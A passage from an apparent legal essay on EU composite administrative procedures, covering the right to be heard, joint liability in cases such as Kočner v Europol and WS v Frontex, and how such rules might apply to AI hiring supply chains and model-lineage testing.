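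R.N.N.S. would have benefited from the same reasoning. EU law also sets out an exhaustive list of grounds for refusing his type of visa, but he needed two courts where IFAW needed one. The 2020 judgment does not mention the earlier case. The likeliest explanation is that no EU institution took part in the visa decision, and courts in one member state do not normally review the acts of another. Dutch judges would also be badly placed to assess Hungarian security information, which is a reason for caution but not for denying them any power of review. When judges review their own authorities' visa decisions, the Court already limits them to checking for a solid factual basis and obvious errors. It could have allowed Dutch courts the same limited review of Hungary's objection.

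### When a missed hearing undoes the final decision

An error at an early stage can make the final decision unlawful even if the last authority made no mistake of its own. Lawyers call this derivative illegality. Some of the clearest examples concern the right to be heard, which entitles people to give their views before an authority takes a decision that significantly harms their interests.

*Commission of the European Communities v Lisrestal*, decided by the Court of Justice in 1996, involved five Portuguese companies that had taken part in a scheme to train 1,687 young people, partly funded by the European Social Fund. EU inspectors visited two of the companies in early 1990. They found that subcontractors without the necessary facilities or experience had run the whole scheme, and they suspected false contracts and invoices. That October, the Portuguese authority told the companies that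 an investigation had taken place, but not what it had found.

In June 1991 the Commission sent the findings to the Portuguese authority and gave it 30 days to comment. Without asking the companies, the authority replied that it had no comments and accepted the proposed cut. The Commission then demanded the return of about 138 million escudos (roughly €690,000), although the companies had not seen the inspectors' reports.

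The Commission defended this by arguing that it dealt only with the Portuguese state, which dealt with the companies. It added that consulting every recipient would be extremely difficult and would change how the fund worked. The Court of Justice replied that practical difficulties cannot justify breaching a fundamental right, and that the Commission knew who the recipients were anyway. As in Branco, the Commission was responsible for the cut. Because nobody had heard the companies, the Court upheld the annulment of the Commission's decision.

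Both authorities had stayed silent in *Lisrestal*. The Court of Justice's *Mediocurso* (2000) shows more clearly how a fault at national level can spread, because the Portuguese authority did meet the company in that case. Auditors had found irregularities in two of Mediocurso's training projects. The company first saw their reports at the meeting on 10 September 1991, where it had to comment on the spot or not at all. The next day the authority wrote to demand repayment.

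Mediocurso did not reply to the letter but went to the Portuguese courts. Almost five years later the Commission adopted two decisions confirming the cuts, and noted that the company had sent no comments. The Court of First Instance blamed Mediocurso for not commenting. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the letter had asked for money and not for comments, and because one day was not a reasonable time to study the reports. Nobody had later shown the company a draft of the Commission's decisions. The Court annulled both decisions, although the inadequate meeting had taken place in Portugal.

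The companies did not have to prove in either case that a hearing would have saved their money. The Court observed only that Mediocurso could perhaps have argued that the cuts were disproportionate. This makes the right easier to enforce, but a company that wins may get only a new procedure, in which the Commission can hold a proper hearing and reach the same result.

Derivative illegality applies only when the final authority has discretion, which the Commission had in both cases but not in Borelli. It also applies mainly to breaches of EU law, such as the right to be heard. If the Portuguese authority had broken a purely Portuguese procedural rule, the breach could have fallen into the gap that Brito Bastos describes.

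### Who has to hold the hearing

In the Social Fund cases, the Court of Justice accepted a hearing "by or on behalf of the Commission". The national authority could therefore hold the hearing, but if it did so badly, the Commission's decision was at risk. The answers differed in cases about import duty refunds.

France-aviation, which maintained light aircraft, imported spare parts that were exempt from duty if used in civil aircraft but not in military ones. It usually could not tell in advance where a part would end up. From July 1990, French customs made it pay duty on all the parts and reclaim the duty on civil ones afterwards. It asked for a refund of about 1.6 million francs. The French authorities supported the claim and told the Commission that the company had not been negligent. But they left much of what they themselves had done out of the file, including their correspondence with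 the company about refunds. The company never saw the file, and the Commission refused the refund, partly because it considered the company obviously negligent.

In *France-aviation v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Court of First Instance annulled that refusal. It held that the national authority should hear the company first, since the rules did not provide for direct contact between the company and the Commission. But because the Commission was about to reject the French authorities' view and accuse the company of serious carelessness, it should have arranged for those authorities to hear the company on that point. The court also did not accept the Commission's assurance that more information would have made no difference.

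*The Right to Be Heard in Composite Administrative Procedures* (Eckes and Mendes, 2011) traces how the case law then developed. In two customs cases in 1998, the same court required the Commission to hear the applicant directly when it intended to depart from the national authority's view. Meanwhile, the Commission had begun to ask applicants for a signed statement that they had read the national file and added anything they wished. In *Mehibas Dordtselaan* (2000), the court found this insufficient, because applicants signed before the Commission had formed even a provisional view and so had no accusation to respond to. The customs cases thus came to require a hearing at both levels, while the Social Fund cases still allowed a single hearing at either one.

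Later cases on EU terrorist sanctions shifted responsibility back towards national authorities. The General Court held that these authorities should be the first to protect the suspect's right to be heard. Unlike in France-aviation, it did not make the EU institution responsible for checking how they had done so. Eckes and Mendes suggest that the court may have trusted national authorities because it assumed they would usually be courts, but in practice they were bodies such as finance ministries and national banks.

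Eckes and Mendes argue that the authority that actually determines the content of a decision should hear the affected person directly. They cite Vlaams Fonds, a Social Fund case in which a national hearing took place but the Commission then relied on documents the recipient had never seen. A hearing before the Commission, once its file was complete, would have made this less likely. It would also have meant that the Commission did not have to check hearings it did not run.

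The rule that the authority deciding the outcome must hear the affected person is convincing where one authority clearly decides, as in the Social Fund and customs cases. It is harder to apply to visas. Hungary's objection settled R.N.N.S.'s application, so under the rule Hungary would have had to hear him, but it had only seven days to object and he was in Egypt. Unless the EU lengthened that period, a hearing could realistically take place only after the refusal.

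## Who pays when authorities cause harm together

A court that annuls an unlawful decision does not usually award compensation. Mediocurso, for example, won the annulment of two funding cuts, but would have needed a separate claim for any losses the cuts had caused. Sometimes there is no decision to annul because the harm comes from officials' conduct, such as leaking private messages or forcing an asylum seeker back out to sea. Compensation is then the main remedy. If an EU body and a national authority acted together, the injured person has to work out which of them to sue.

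### What the injured person normally has to prove

In *WS and Others v Frontex*, a case about the EU's border agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) restated the ordinary conditions for EU liability. The claimant must prove that:

- an EU body committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give individuals rights;
- the claimant suffered actual damage;
- the breach directly caused the damage.

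A court can examine the conditions for liability in any order and dismiss the claim as soon as one is missing. The causal link is a particular obstacle when authorities act jointly. The breach must be the "determining cause" of the damage, which requires more than showing that the damage would not have happened without it. An EU agency can therefore argue that its national partner's conduct was the determining cause.

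De Coninck (2023), in *Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime*, divides the difficulty into attribution, which links conduct to a particular body, and causation, which links that body to the damage. Someone outside a joint operation may fail to prove attribution because they cannot tell who did what. Even if they can, they may fail to prove causation because the other body's act came between the conduct and the damage. De Coninck describes this as a problem of "many hands" and explains that the EU's rules on damages were not designed for joint conduct. Double exclusivity also means that no single court can hear a claim against both bodies.

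### Kočner: paying first and dividing the cost later

*Data processing* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *Kočner v Europol*, describes a claim that succeeded despite these difficulties. The Slovak journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová, were murdered in February 2018. Slovak investigators asked Europol, the EU's police agency, to extract the data from two mobile phones that allegedly belonged to Marián Kočner. Europol did so and sent them its reports and a hard disk with the encrypted data. In May 2019, the Slovak press published material from the phones, including transcripts of intimate conversations between Kočner and his girlfriend.

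Kočner claimed €100,000 from Europol, partly for the leak and partly because his name had appeared on so-called mafia lists. The General Court dismissed the claim in 2021, finding no evidence that Europol was behind either the leak or the lists (Riehle 2024, *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability*).

In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the part of that judgment that required Kočner to show who was at fault. It held that Europol and the member state where the damage occurred were jointly and severally liable, so Kočner could claim his full loss from either. He only had to show that unlawful data processing during their cooperation had harmed him. The Court awarded him €2,000 for the disclosure of the intimate conversations.

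The injured person can sue Europol in the EU courts or the member state in its own courts. Whichever body loses pays the compensation, and the injured person does not have to wait for the two bodies to settle who should bear the cost. If they disagree, Europol's Management Board decides by a two-thirds majority. De Coninck notes that the EU courts could review the Board's decision.

These rules depend on specific wording in the Europol Regulation. Recital 57, part of its introductory text, states that a person may not know whether Europol or a member state caused the damage, and provides for joint and several liability. But recitals are not binding, and the binding provision, Article 50, refers to compensation from Europol or the member state without mentioning joint liability. The General Court had therefore applied the ordinary conditions. Advocate General Rantos thought the article should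 have the meaning indicated in the recital, partly because the Commission's first proposal for the regulation already contained joint and several liability. The Court of Justice also found that the regulation established joint and several liability.

People harmed by other EU agencies cannot assume that they have the same protection. In *WS*, the Court described joint and several liability as a departure from the general principles of EU liability. (EU product law separately provides for joint liability among companies.)

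### Paying for what a partner did

Joint and several liability normally applies to several wrongdoers and lets the injured person collect the full amount from any of them. It does not in itself excuse that person from proving that each one did something wrong, but in Kočner the Court held Europol liable without that proof. Europol may therefore have had to pay for a leak by a Slovak official.

That seems unfair to Europol, but otherwise Kočner would have borne the loss because he could not see inside an investigation that targeted him. The two bodies knew much more than he did about who had handled the data. Europol can also try to recover the money in the second stage, though a member state might doubt that Europol's own Management Board is neutral.

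Before the judgment, De Coninck raised the more technical objection that the usual causation test requires an unbroken chain from one body's conduct to the damage, which is impossible to establish if nobody has to identify that body. The Court solved this by starting the chain at the unlawful processing. This works if the leak must have come from one of the two partners, but less well if an outsider could also have obtained the data, because the claimant would still have to show that the leak arose from the cooperation.

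In *WS*, Frontex raised a different objection, that it could share liability with Greece only if the Greek authorities were liable under Greek law, which EU courts have no jurisdiction to decide. Brito Bastos identified the same obstacle to reviewing national preparatory acts. This obstacle matters less in a case like Kočner's, where the disclosure violated his right to private life under EU law whichever body was responsible.

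De Coninck also considers how joint liability might change agencies' behaviour. Agencies would have less reason to blame their partners and more reason to agree in advance on who is responsible for what. But they might also become less willing to help member states. There is no evidence yet on which effect is stronger, and an award of €2,000 is unlikely to change agencies' behaviour much.

### WS: a duty to check

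The claimants in *WS* were a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children, who arrived on the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016. Five days later, at a reception centre, they told the authorities they wanted to apply for asylum. On 20 October they were flown to Türkiye in a joint return operation coordinated by Frontex. According to *The Luxembourg Showdown*, a commentary on the case, they believed they were going to Athens. They later fled to Iraq because they feared that Türkiye would send them back to Syria.

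The family complained to Frontex in January 2017. The Greek police investigated but refused to release their report, which they considered confidential, and Frontex closed the complaint in October 2020. The family then sued Frontex for about €136,000. They argued that Greece had never issued a return decision, the written order that must precede a removal, and that Frontex should have noticed.

In 2023 the General Court dismissed the family's claim against Frontex for lack of a causal link. Only member states can decide on asylum and returns, and the court regarded Frontex as a provider of technical and operational support. This reasoning in effect meant that only the authority that made the decision could be liable. The court also held that Greece was in principle solely responsible for what happened on the flight, and that the family had gone to Iraq by choice.

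On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice set aside most of that judgment. It held that Frontex must verify that a written, enforceable return decision exists for every person on a joint return flight. Frontex may not examine whether the decision is correct, but checking that one exists does not interfere with Greece's powers. (Dutch courts had a similarly limited role in reviewing Hungary's objection to R.N.N.S.'s visa.) A body can therefore be liable for its own failure even when another authority made the decision.

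Frontex argued that the duty of sincere cooperation entitled it to trust the documents it received from national authorities. The Court did not need to decide how far Frontex could rely on such documents, because Greece had sent only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show that any of them was subject to a return decision. The argument might carry more weight if Greece had sent a list of return decisions that turned out to be false.

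The duty is also narrow, because the judgment requires Frontex to check only that return decisions exist. If Greece had issued the family a plainly unlawful written decision, Frontex could have confirmed that it existed and still coordinated the flight. Verfassungsblog (2026), an academic law blog, interprets the ruling more broadly, as requiring Frontex to assess the lawfulness of its operations before, during and after they take place. The judgment partly supports this reading, because it also refers to Frontex's general duty to monitor respect for fundamental rights.

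A breach of this duty does not automatically make Frontex liable. The Court left it to the General Court to decide whether any failure to check had caused the family's losses. Frontex could still argue, for example, that Greece would have removed them without its help. However, the Court made one part of the causal test easier to meet. The family's decision to flee to Iraq does not break the causal link if it was a reasonable response to their situation, even if they had other options.

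The family had also argued that Frontex and Greece were jointly and severally liable, but the Court refused to consider this because the family had not raised it in the General Court. The form of liability could greatly affect how much a family can collect from Frontex. Suppose a family loses €100,000 and a court finds that Frontex's failure to check caused €30,000 of it. If Frontex is liable only for its own failure, it pays €30,000 and the family must pursue Greece for the rest. Under joint and several liability, the family could collect the full €100,000 from Frontex, which would then have to seek €70,000 from Greece.

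### Hamoudi: when the agency has the evidence

Unlike the family in *WS*, who could show that they had been on the flight, Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, had trouble proving that he was present at the events he complained of. In *Hamoudi v Frontex*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) decided on the same day as *WS*, he gave the following account. He landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people on 28 April 2020, hoping to apply for asylum. The police confiscated their phones, drove them to a beach and put them on a raft without an engine. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. While they were at sea, a surveillance plane that Hamoudi believed Frontex was operating flew over them twice.

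Hamoudi claimed €500,000 from Frontex, which had two operations in the area at the time. His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative group Bellingcat and four stills from videos in the article. The General Court considered this plainly insufficient to prove that he had been there. It dismissed the case in December 2023 without holding a hearing or ordering Frontex to produce the documents he had asked for.

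Claimants must normally provide conclusive proof of their damage, but the Court of Justice held that this was too much to require of someone in Hamoudi's position. When authorities force people back without identifying them and take their phones, those people can hardly collect evidence. Frontex has a duty to monitor respect for fundamental rights and is likely to hold relevant information, especially where it is operating. If claimants had to provide conclusive proof, Frontex could in practice be immune from such claims.

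Claimants therefore need only initial evidence that a pushback involving Frontex took place and that they were present. A detailed, specific and consistent statement can be enough. The General Court must then investigate, which in this case includes obtaining the relevant information from Frontex. If the investigation does not rebut the initial evidence, the court must treat the pushback and the claimant's presence as proven.

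Frontex argued that a court's investigation should not make up for gaps in a claimant's evidence, and that no court could presume Hamoudi had been present. This argument has some force, because a person who was never on the raft could base a convincing statement on the Bellingcat article, and Frontex would struggle to disprove it if nobody had recorded who was on board. The main safeguard is that the General Court can question claimants under oath and compare their answers with Frontex's records.

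Those records may well contain something useful. Frontex said it had received no information about the incident. But a report by the EU's anti-fraud office, parts of which the media had published, mentioned collective expulsions on those two days. It also said that two Frontex units had confirmed that the Bellingcat article was credible. The Court held that Frontex could not rely on its lack of knowledge without explaining it.

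Kunst (2026), in *Frontex before the EU Courts*, notes that the Court eased the burden of proof but did not reverse it. Kunst also regrets that the judgment does not mention reports by the UN and non-governmental organisations, which the European Court of Human Rights has used to establish a systematic practice of pushbacks in the Aegean.

Kočner and Hamoudi received different kinds of help. Kočner did not have to prove which body was at fault, but the leak of the transcripts was obvious. Hamoudi needs less evidence that the event took place, but he still has to prove that Frontex itself seriously breached its duties and that the breach caused his damage. That will be difficult, because by his own account the Greek authorities put him out to sea. He has to connect his treatment to something Frontex did or failed to do, such as not reporting the incident or not suspending its operations.

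### Back in the General Court

Both Frontex cases returned to the General Court, which does not appear to have issued a new judgment in either. Frontex has therefore not yet had to pay under the new rulings, although the family's flight was in 2016 and the events Hamoudi describes were in 2020. Kunst thinks the family's prospects are relatively strong and Hamoudi's are weaker, because of the causal link.

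Greece agreed to pay each member of the family €12,500, or €75,000 in total, plus €1,500 for costs, in a settlement that the European Court of Human Rights approved in February 2023. If the General Court finds Frontex liable, it may have to decide how much of the family's loss this payment has already covered.

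## Whether rules for public authorities can guide private AI supply chains

The rules on composite procedures bind only public authorities, but lawmakers could still borrow from them for AI supply chains. The rejected job applicant is in much the same position as R.N.N.S., who could not trace the objection to his visa. The argument for borrowing the rules runs as follows:

1. Several organisations jointly produce the outcome.
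2. The affected person sees only the last of them.
3. A remedy is real only if that person can learn who contributed what, and where to contest it.
4. Each material contribution should therefore be traceable and challengeable.

A contribution is material if the outcome could have been different without it. The argument is an analogy, so it cannot show that companies already owe these duties. At most, it gives legislators who accept the duties for authorities a reason to consider them for companies.

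### Testing the argument on the job applicant

The foundation model and the vendor jointly caused the applicant's rejection, since neither the model's 3-point penalty nor the vendor's 5-point penalty would alone have put her below the cut-off of 70. Many real rejections will be simpler. If the fine-tuning had taken off all 8 points, she would need to show fault by just one company, and rules for joint decisions would add less.

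She also sees only the employer, which sent the rejection. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to tell people when these systems are used on them. But AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's summary of a 2026 amending law, says the duties for such systems start only on 2 December 2027. Even then, she would learn that the employer used AI, but not necessarily who made it. In one respect she is worse off than R.N.N.S., because the Dutch minister knew that Hungary had objected and could have told him. The employer does not know that its tool penalises gaps in a CV, so a duty to disclose would achieve little unless the vendor also had to inform the employer.

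The third premise holds for correcting the tool but much less for compensation. As Kočner's case showed, a person can get compensation without tracing anything if the law makes all the partners liable. But if the applicant applies to another employer that uses the same tool, she will lose the same 8 points, and nobody can prevent this without finding out where the penalty comes from.

The conclusion leaves open where she should be able to challenge each contribution. Suing three companies separately would burden her even more than the two lawsuits that a visa applicant may need. The single review in Berlusconi is a better model in this respect, although it leaves a gap for breaches of national law.

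### What each rule would mean in the hiring chain

The employer is the decisive contributor under the test from Borelli and Berlusconi, because it was free to ignore the score. If the vendor had set the cut-off and the employer could not change it, the vendor would be decisive.

The test's reliance on formal power is a serious weakness when software is involved. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, a 2023 article on public authorities, warn of a trompe-l'oeil effect, in which an official formally makes the decision but cannot check the automated work behind it. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They also give a practical reason, which is that an official who wanted to redo the work would have to search every relevant database by hand and would seldom have the time. An employer with 900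 applications would also struggle to find the time to redo the software's work.

Csatlós (2026), in *Tracing an Unfinished Arc*, similarly argues that composite procedures separate the review of legality from where authorities actually decide, and that shared databases and automated systems can shape outcomes much as legal rules do. A legislator borrowing the test might therefore ask whether the employer had enough time and information to disagree, as well as the power. But courts would then need evidence about how each employer works, and the test would lose much of its certainty.

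The visa ruling suggests that the rejection should name the vendor and the model provider as upstream contributors, give the gap in the applicant's CV as a ground, and tell her whom to contact. The names would be easy to provide once the vendor had passed them on, but the ground would be much harder because somebody would first have to discover that the gap had contributed to the rejection.

Under derivative illegality, an upstream defect would make the final decision defective too. The employer could not defend the rejection by showing that it had used the tool carefully, because the vendor's hiring records were biased. The applicant would probably win a fresh assessment, as Mediocurso won a new procedure, but might still not get an interview.

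EU courts do not give every defect this effect. Galetta and Hofmann cite *Kamino*, a 2014 customs case in which the Court of Justice held that a failure to hear someone leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without that failure. By that standard, the foundation model's 3-point penalty would count against this applicant's rejection, but not against the rejection of someone who would have scored 60 without any penalty.

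Kočner's case suggests compensating the applicant before dividing the cost. She could claim her whole loss from any of the three companies and leave them to argue about the 3 points and the 5. Legislators would have to provide for this expressly, as they did for Europol. It would also help her less than it helped Kočner, because the leak of his messages was obvious, while she has only a rejection, and most rejections are justified.

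### How companies differ from authorities

There is a good reason to ask less of companies than of public authorities. An authority that refuses a visa exercises public power, and the applicant cannot ask a competing authority for the same visa. A private employer can largely choose whom to interview, and a job applicant can look for work elsewhere.

The best reply is that EU law already requires some companies to give reasons for their decisions. Rodriguez de las Heras Ballell (2022) compares two such duties. Under the Digital Services Act, online services must give users a statement of reasons for certain decisions. Under the directive on platform work, which was a proposal at the time, companies such as delivery apps must give workers written reasons for significant decisions. A job applicant's freedom to apply elsewhere is also worth less if other employers use tools built on the same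 foundation model.

The Court of Justice has also dealt with companies that had to weigh fundamental rights. The EU's copyright directive in effect required online platforms to screen user uploads, and so to balance free expression against property rights. As Galetta and Hofmann recount, the Court held in *Poland v Parliament* (2022) that legislation must set clear and precise rules for such measures and provide minimum safeguards, especially where the process is automated. But the legislator had given those platforms a public policy task, which a company hiring staff does not have. The case therefore supports new legislation, but no available argument allows a court to treat the vendor as if it were a public authority.

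The legal sources of the rights are a further obstacle, because they do not bind a software vendor. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, applies only to EU institutions and bodies. Galetta and Hofmann explain that similar rights exist as general principles, which also bind member states.

Ordinary legislation fills part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision about them. *The deadline moved* (Appleton, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed Article 86 from August 2026 to December 2027. Under Article 86, the applicant will be able to demand an explanation only from the employer, not from the vendor or the model provider,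 and the article does not entitle her to a hearing before the rejection.

Companies take part in some of the EU's newer composite arrangements. *New Regulatory Approaches under the EU's Legislation on Digitalisation* (Hofmann, 2025) describes networks in which EU agencies and national regulators work alongside private bodies that write technical standards and companies that assess their own risks. These companies help carry out regulation but do not jointly decide one person's case, so the arrangements do not make the hiring chain a composite procedure.

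#### Order and purpose

Legislation sets the order of steps in a composite procedure and the effect of each, so a court can identify the decisive authority. The hiring chain instead depends on contracts that the companies can change. Legislators can partly overcome this problem by assigning duties to roles, as the AI Act does.

They cannot so easily change the fact that a preparatory act concerns a particular case. Hungary objected to R.N.N.S., and the Bank of Italy wrote a draft about Fininvest's shares. The model provider, by contrast, trained its model without knowing that the applicant existed, so its contribution is more like a general rule than an opinion about her. *Digital Administration*, a 2023 study by Hofmann, Mir and Schneider of AI in the EU's own administration, likewise compares automated systems with administrative rule-making, because their design settles parts of many later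 decisions in advance.

The analogy with public authorities is therefore stronger for the vendor, whose tool scored the individual applicant, than for the model provider. It would make little sense for the model provider to hear every job applicant. Testing the model before release would be more useful, along with a way for complaints about individual cases to reach the provider.

#### Missing reasons

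The Hungarian authorities presumably had a reason for their objection, although they did not disclose it. The foundation model's 3-point penalty came from a statistical association that nobody chose or wrote down, so there was no reason of that kind to disclose.

In response, Galetta and Hofmann propose that the reasons for a decision disclose that the authority used an automated system, which data the system took into account, how it processed them, and how its output influenced the result. They consider this more useful than a general description of the software. A French law of 2016 gives people a right to learn the criteria and weightings of algorithms used in administrative decisions, but Galetta and Hofmann do not find the early experience with it very promising.

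Their proposal should work well when the data are wrong. If the hiring tool had mixed up two candidates' CVs, a record of the data would reveal it. But a complete record of this applicant's case would show only that the tool used the right CV and scored it 68. Other software can generate an explanation afterwards, but Galetta and Hofmann warn that this explanation may differ from what influenced the output, because such software learns which considerations count as legitimate.

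The vendor could learn more by submitting the same CV with the gap filled in. The score would rise to 76, which would reveal the 8-point penalty and give the applicant something close to a reason. But this test would not show that 3 points came from the foundation model and 5 from the fine-tuning. Unless a technical method can separate the two, a duty to give reasons cannot make each company's contribution traceable, and none of the replies solves this problem.

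#### Secrets and contracts

Public authorities also keep some information secret, and the visa ruling requires them to give the essence of their reasons only "where appropriate". In private chains, trade secrets and contract terms can keep information even from a company's own customers. One solution is to give access to a regulator instead of the applicant. Hofmann, Mir and Schneider point to the Digital Services Act, which gives supervisory authorities access to data held by very large online platforms. Companies may also have more to show a regulator than before. Hofmann observes that EU digital laws increasingly require them to track where their information comes from and how they use it, and compares this task to managing a supply chain.

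Customers are unlikely to obtain the same access by bargaining. Eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and migration databases, buys systems that match travellers' faces and fingerprints with stored records. A consortium won a €302 million contract to develop two of them. Hofmann, Mir and Schneider, who interviewed an eu-LISA official in 2021, report that the contractors treated their training data as a business secret. The agency set the specifications and tested the systems, but did not know what data the contractors had used or whether it contained racial or gender bias. A small employer has little chance of getting this information if a public agency could not get it with a contract of that size.

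### Public authorities that use AI

When an authority uses AI in a composite procedure, the rules for public authorities apply directly rather than by analogy, because the authority already owes the affected person reasons and a hearing. Smuha notes in *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* that authorities increasingly hand over administrative acts, and the smaller decisions those acts are based on, to algorithmic systems. *European Union* (2026) reports that EU bodies use AI extensively. The European Central Bank, for example, uses it to query data on the banks it supervises.

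Hofmann, Mir and Schneider found no published overview of AI in the EU's administration when they began their research, and even the Commission had no central record, so they interviewed officials at the Commission's agriculture department and three agencies.

The agriculture department was testing a system that checks satellite images for breaches of farm subsidy rules. National authorities normally had to inspect 5% of subsidised crops on the ground, whereas the system was meant to cover every field. It only issued alerts, and a person examined the image or visited the farm before an authority refused or reclaimed a subsidy. The right to be heard works well here, because a farmer can see the alleged breach and show that the image is misleading.

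A mistake at the European Food Safety Authority would be harder to notice. When it assesses the risks of a substance, it uses software to discard irrelevant scientific papers based on their titles and abstracts. This typically reduces several thousand papers to a few hundred and replaces one of the two experts who would otherwise screen them. An expert still writes the final opinion, but if the software has discarded an important study, the expert may never see it. The report discloses that the experts used the software. Hofmann, Mir and Schneider add that a public consultation, if there is one, may reveal the missing study.

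The Model Rules that these three scholars helped to write require an authority to investigate each case carefully, and they argue that the authority keeps this duty even if a contractor designed its software. As in Branco, the authority that issues the decision cannot escape responsibility by pointing to someone else's work. This helps the affected person, who needs to challenge only one decision. But administrative law reaches the contractor only through the authority, so even where the rules apply directly, they do not make the upstream company answer to the affected person.

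Tracing can be difficult even among authorities, because AI systems scan databases and link different pieces of data, as Hofmann (2025) describes in *Rethinking the Notion of the File*. The affected person has a right to see the file, but it may be unclear what the file now includes. Galetta and Hofmann argue that it should include the information sources and the specific data the system used, even if several national and EU authorities handled them. Authorities would have to tag each item of data with its origin, so that someone could discover, for example, that a wrong entry in a shared database came from another country.

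The Court of Justice has also restricted the AI that authorities may use. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers, it ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention or review. Galetta and Hofmann interpret this as excluding only technology that leaves people with too little information to review the result. That reading seems generous, since the passage they quote is about systems that alter their own criteria. A model that stays fixed after training might be acceptable on either reading if officials can review what it does.

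An authority can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing simpler software. The EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa (ETIAS) checks applications against conditions set in advance, such as whether the passport is on a list of stolen documents. Frontex verifies any match, and a member state then decides the application and gives reasons. Hofmann, Mir and Schneider conclude that such a system will often be preferable to opaque machine learning. An employer could make the same choice. A simple rule against gaps in a CV would be just as unfair to the applicant, but she could at least see the rule and contest it.

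### Proposed additions to the model rules

The EU has no general law on administrative procedure. ReNEUAL, a network of administrative law scholars, drafted one between 2009 and 2014 and updated it in 2015. Its Model Rules are a legislative proposal and are not binding. In their 2023 study, Hofmann, Mir and Schneider considered which of the rules needed additions for automated decisions.

| Model rule | Existing content | Addition proposed or considered |
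|---|---|---|
| II-1 | Determines when impact assessments and public participation apply to rule-making | Cover procedural rules that an authority later encodes in software, perhaps only if they are important enough |
| III-10 | Authorities must investigate each case carefully and impartially | Require them to consider relevant facts that the automated procedure would not investigate |
| III-29 | Authorities must give clear reasons | Add safeguards specific to AI, while leaving room to experiment |
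| VI-9 and VI-10 | Data tagging and data quality | Refine the quality standards; explore whether rules on shared data can close gaps left by outsourcing |
| VI-21 | Authorities must independently assess information from shared systems | Adapt the duty to excessive or insufficient reliance on automated results |

The addition to III-10 follows German law and would be the easiest to apply to hiring. If the applicant explained that she had spent the two years caring for a relative, the employer would have to consider this even though the tool could not. This would help only if she had a chance to explain before the rejection became final.

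The duty in VI-21 concerns the same weakness as the trompe-l'oeil effect. It is meant to stop authorities from blindly trusting data from other authorities. An employer with a comparable duty could not treat a score of 68 as conclusive. But independent assessment takes time, and employers usually buy the tool to save time.

The proposals are least specific about reasons. Hofmann, Mir and Schneider worry that strict requirements could block useful technology at an early stage, and suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities could test systems while monitoring them and correcting bad results. They left the exact wording of most additions to later research. ReNEUAL agreed in 2024 to revise the Model Rules for automated procedures and finished the revision in 2026, so the final text may differ from these proposals.

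The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, also written for public authorities, cover suppliers more fully. One article deals with cooperation with the companies that provide the system and its data, and another deals with complaints. For high-risk systems, the rules also provide for independent expert audits and public participation.

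Hofmann, Mir and Schneider do not propose extending the ReNEUAL rules to companies. They criticise the draft AI Act for covering public and private uses together, and reject a "one size fits all" approach. Their main concern is that common rules would impose too few duties on public authorities, which is compatible with imposing more duties on companies. But their objection to uniform rules is also a reason not to copy the ReNEUAL rules unchanged, since duties that suit a border agency may be excessive for an employer with twelve staff.

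## Tracing harm to one contributor's work

In the hiring example, the 3-point and 5-point penalties were known. A real investigator would have to find out which model the vendor used and whether the penalty for gaps came from that model or from the fine-tuning, and then decide how much of the harm to attribute to each company. Tests can now identify the underlying model fairly well. Locating the source of a behaviour is harder, and dividing the harm between companies takes value judgements as well as measurements.

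### Identifying the underlying model

The documentation that would show where a model came from is often missing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Companies also dispute where models come from. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared internal measurements of a Huawei model with those of an Alibaba model and found a correlation of 0.927, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

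Lineage tests look for similarities that a modified model inherits from its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe one that only requires sending prompts and reading the responses:

1. The tester sends the same random text fragments to the suspect model and its suspected parent, avoiding phrases that almost any model would complete in the same way.
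2. The tester counts how often the two models produce the same next token (a word or part of a word).
3. The tester repeats the comparison between the suspect and several control models, which have similar abilities but are not its ancestors.
4. A statistical test checks whether the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Agreement with one model on 40% of the fragments would be little evidence that a hiring tool descends from that model if the tool also agreed with unrelated models on 39%.

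Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. With more prompts, the test found more real relationships but also reported more false ones, because it began to detect weak similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. When the test used only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships it reported in the more varied of two benchmarks were real.

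The test did much worse when Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, ran it and three others on 770 pairs of models. With each test's threshold set so that it wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, the four tests found only 7% to 19% of the related pairs. Much of the problem was that some models received plain text while others received the same prompts in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the best of the four found 82% of the related pairs. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) also reports poor results for earlier tests that rely on queries alone.

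Zhang and colleagues' own test resembles the way scholars trace copies of a manuscript through inherited variants. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions, and on each one the source model consistently gives a particular wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give. The tester counts how often the suspect model repeats those answers. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the source matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched it on 10. Overall, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs and again wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones.

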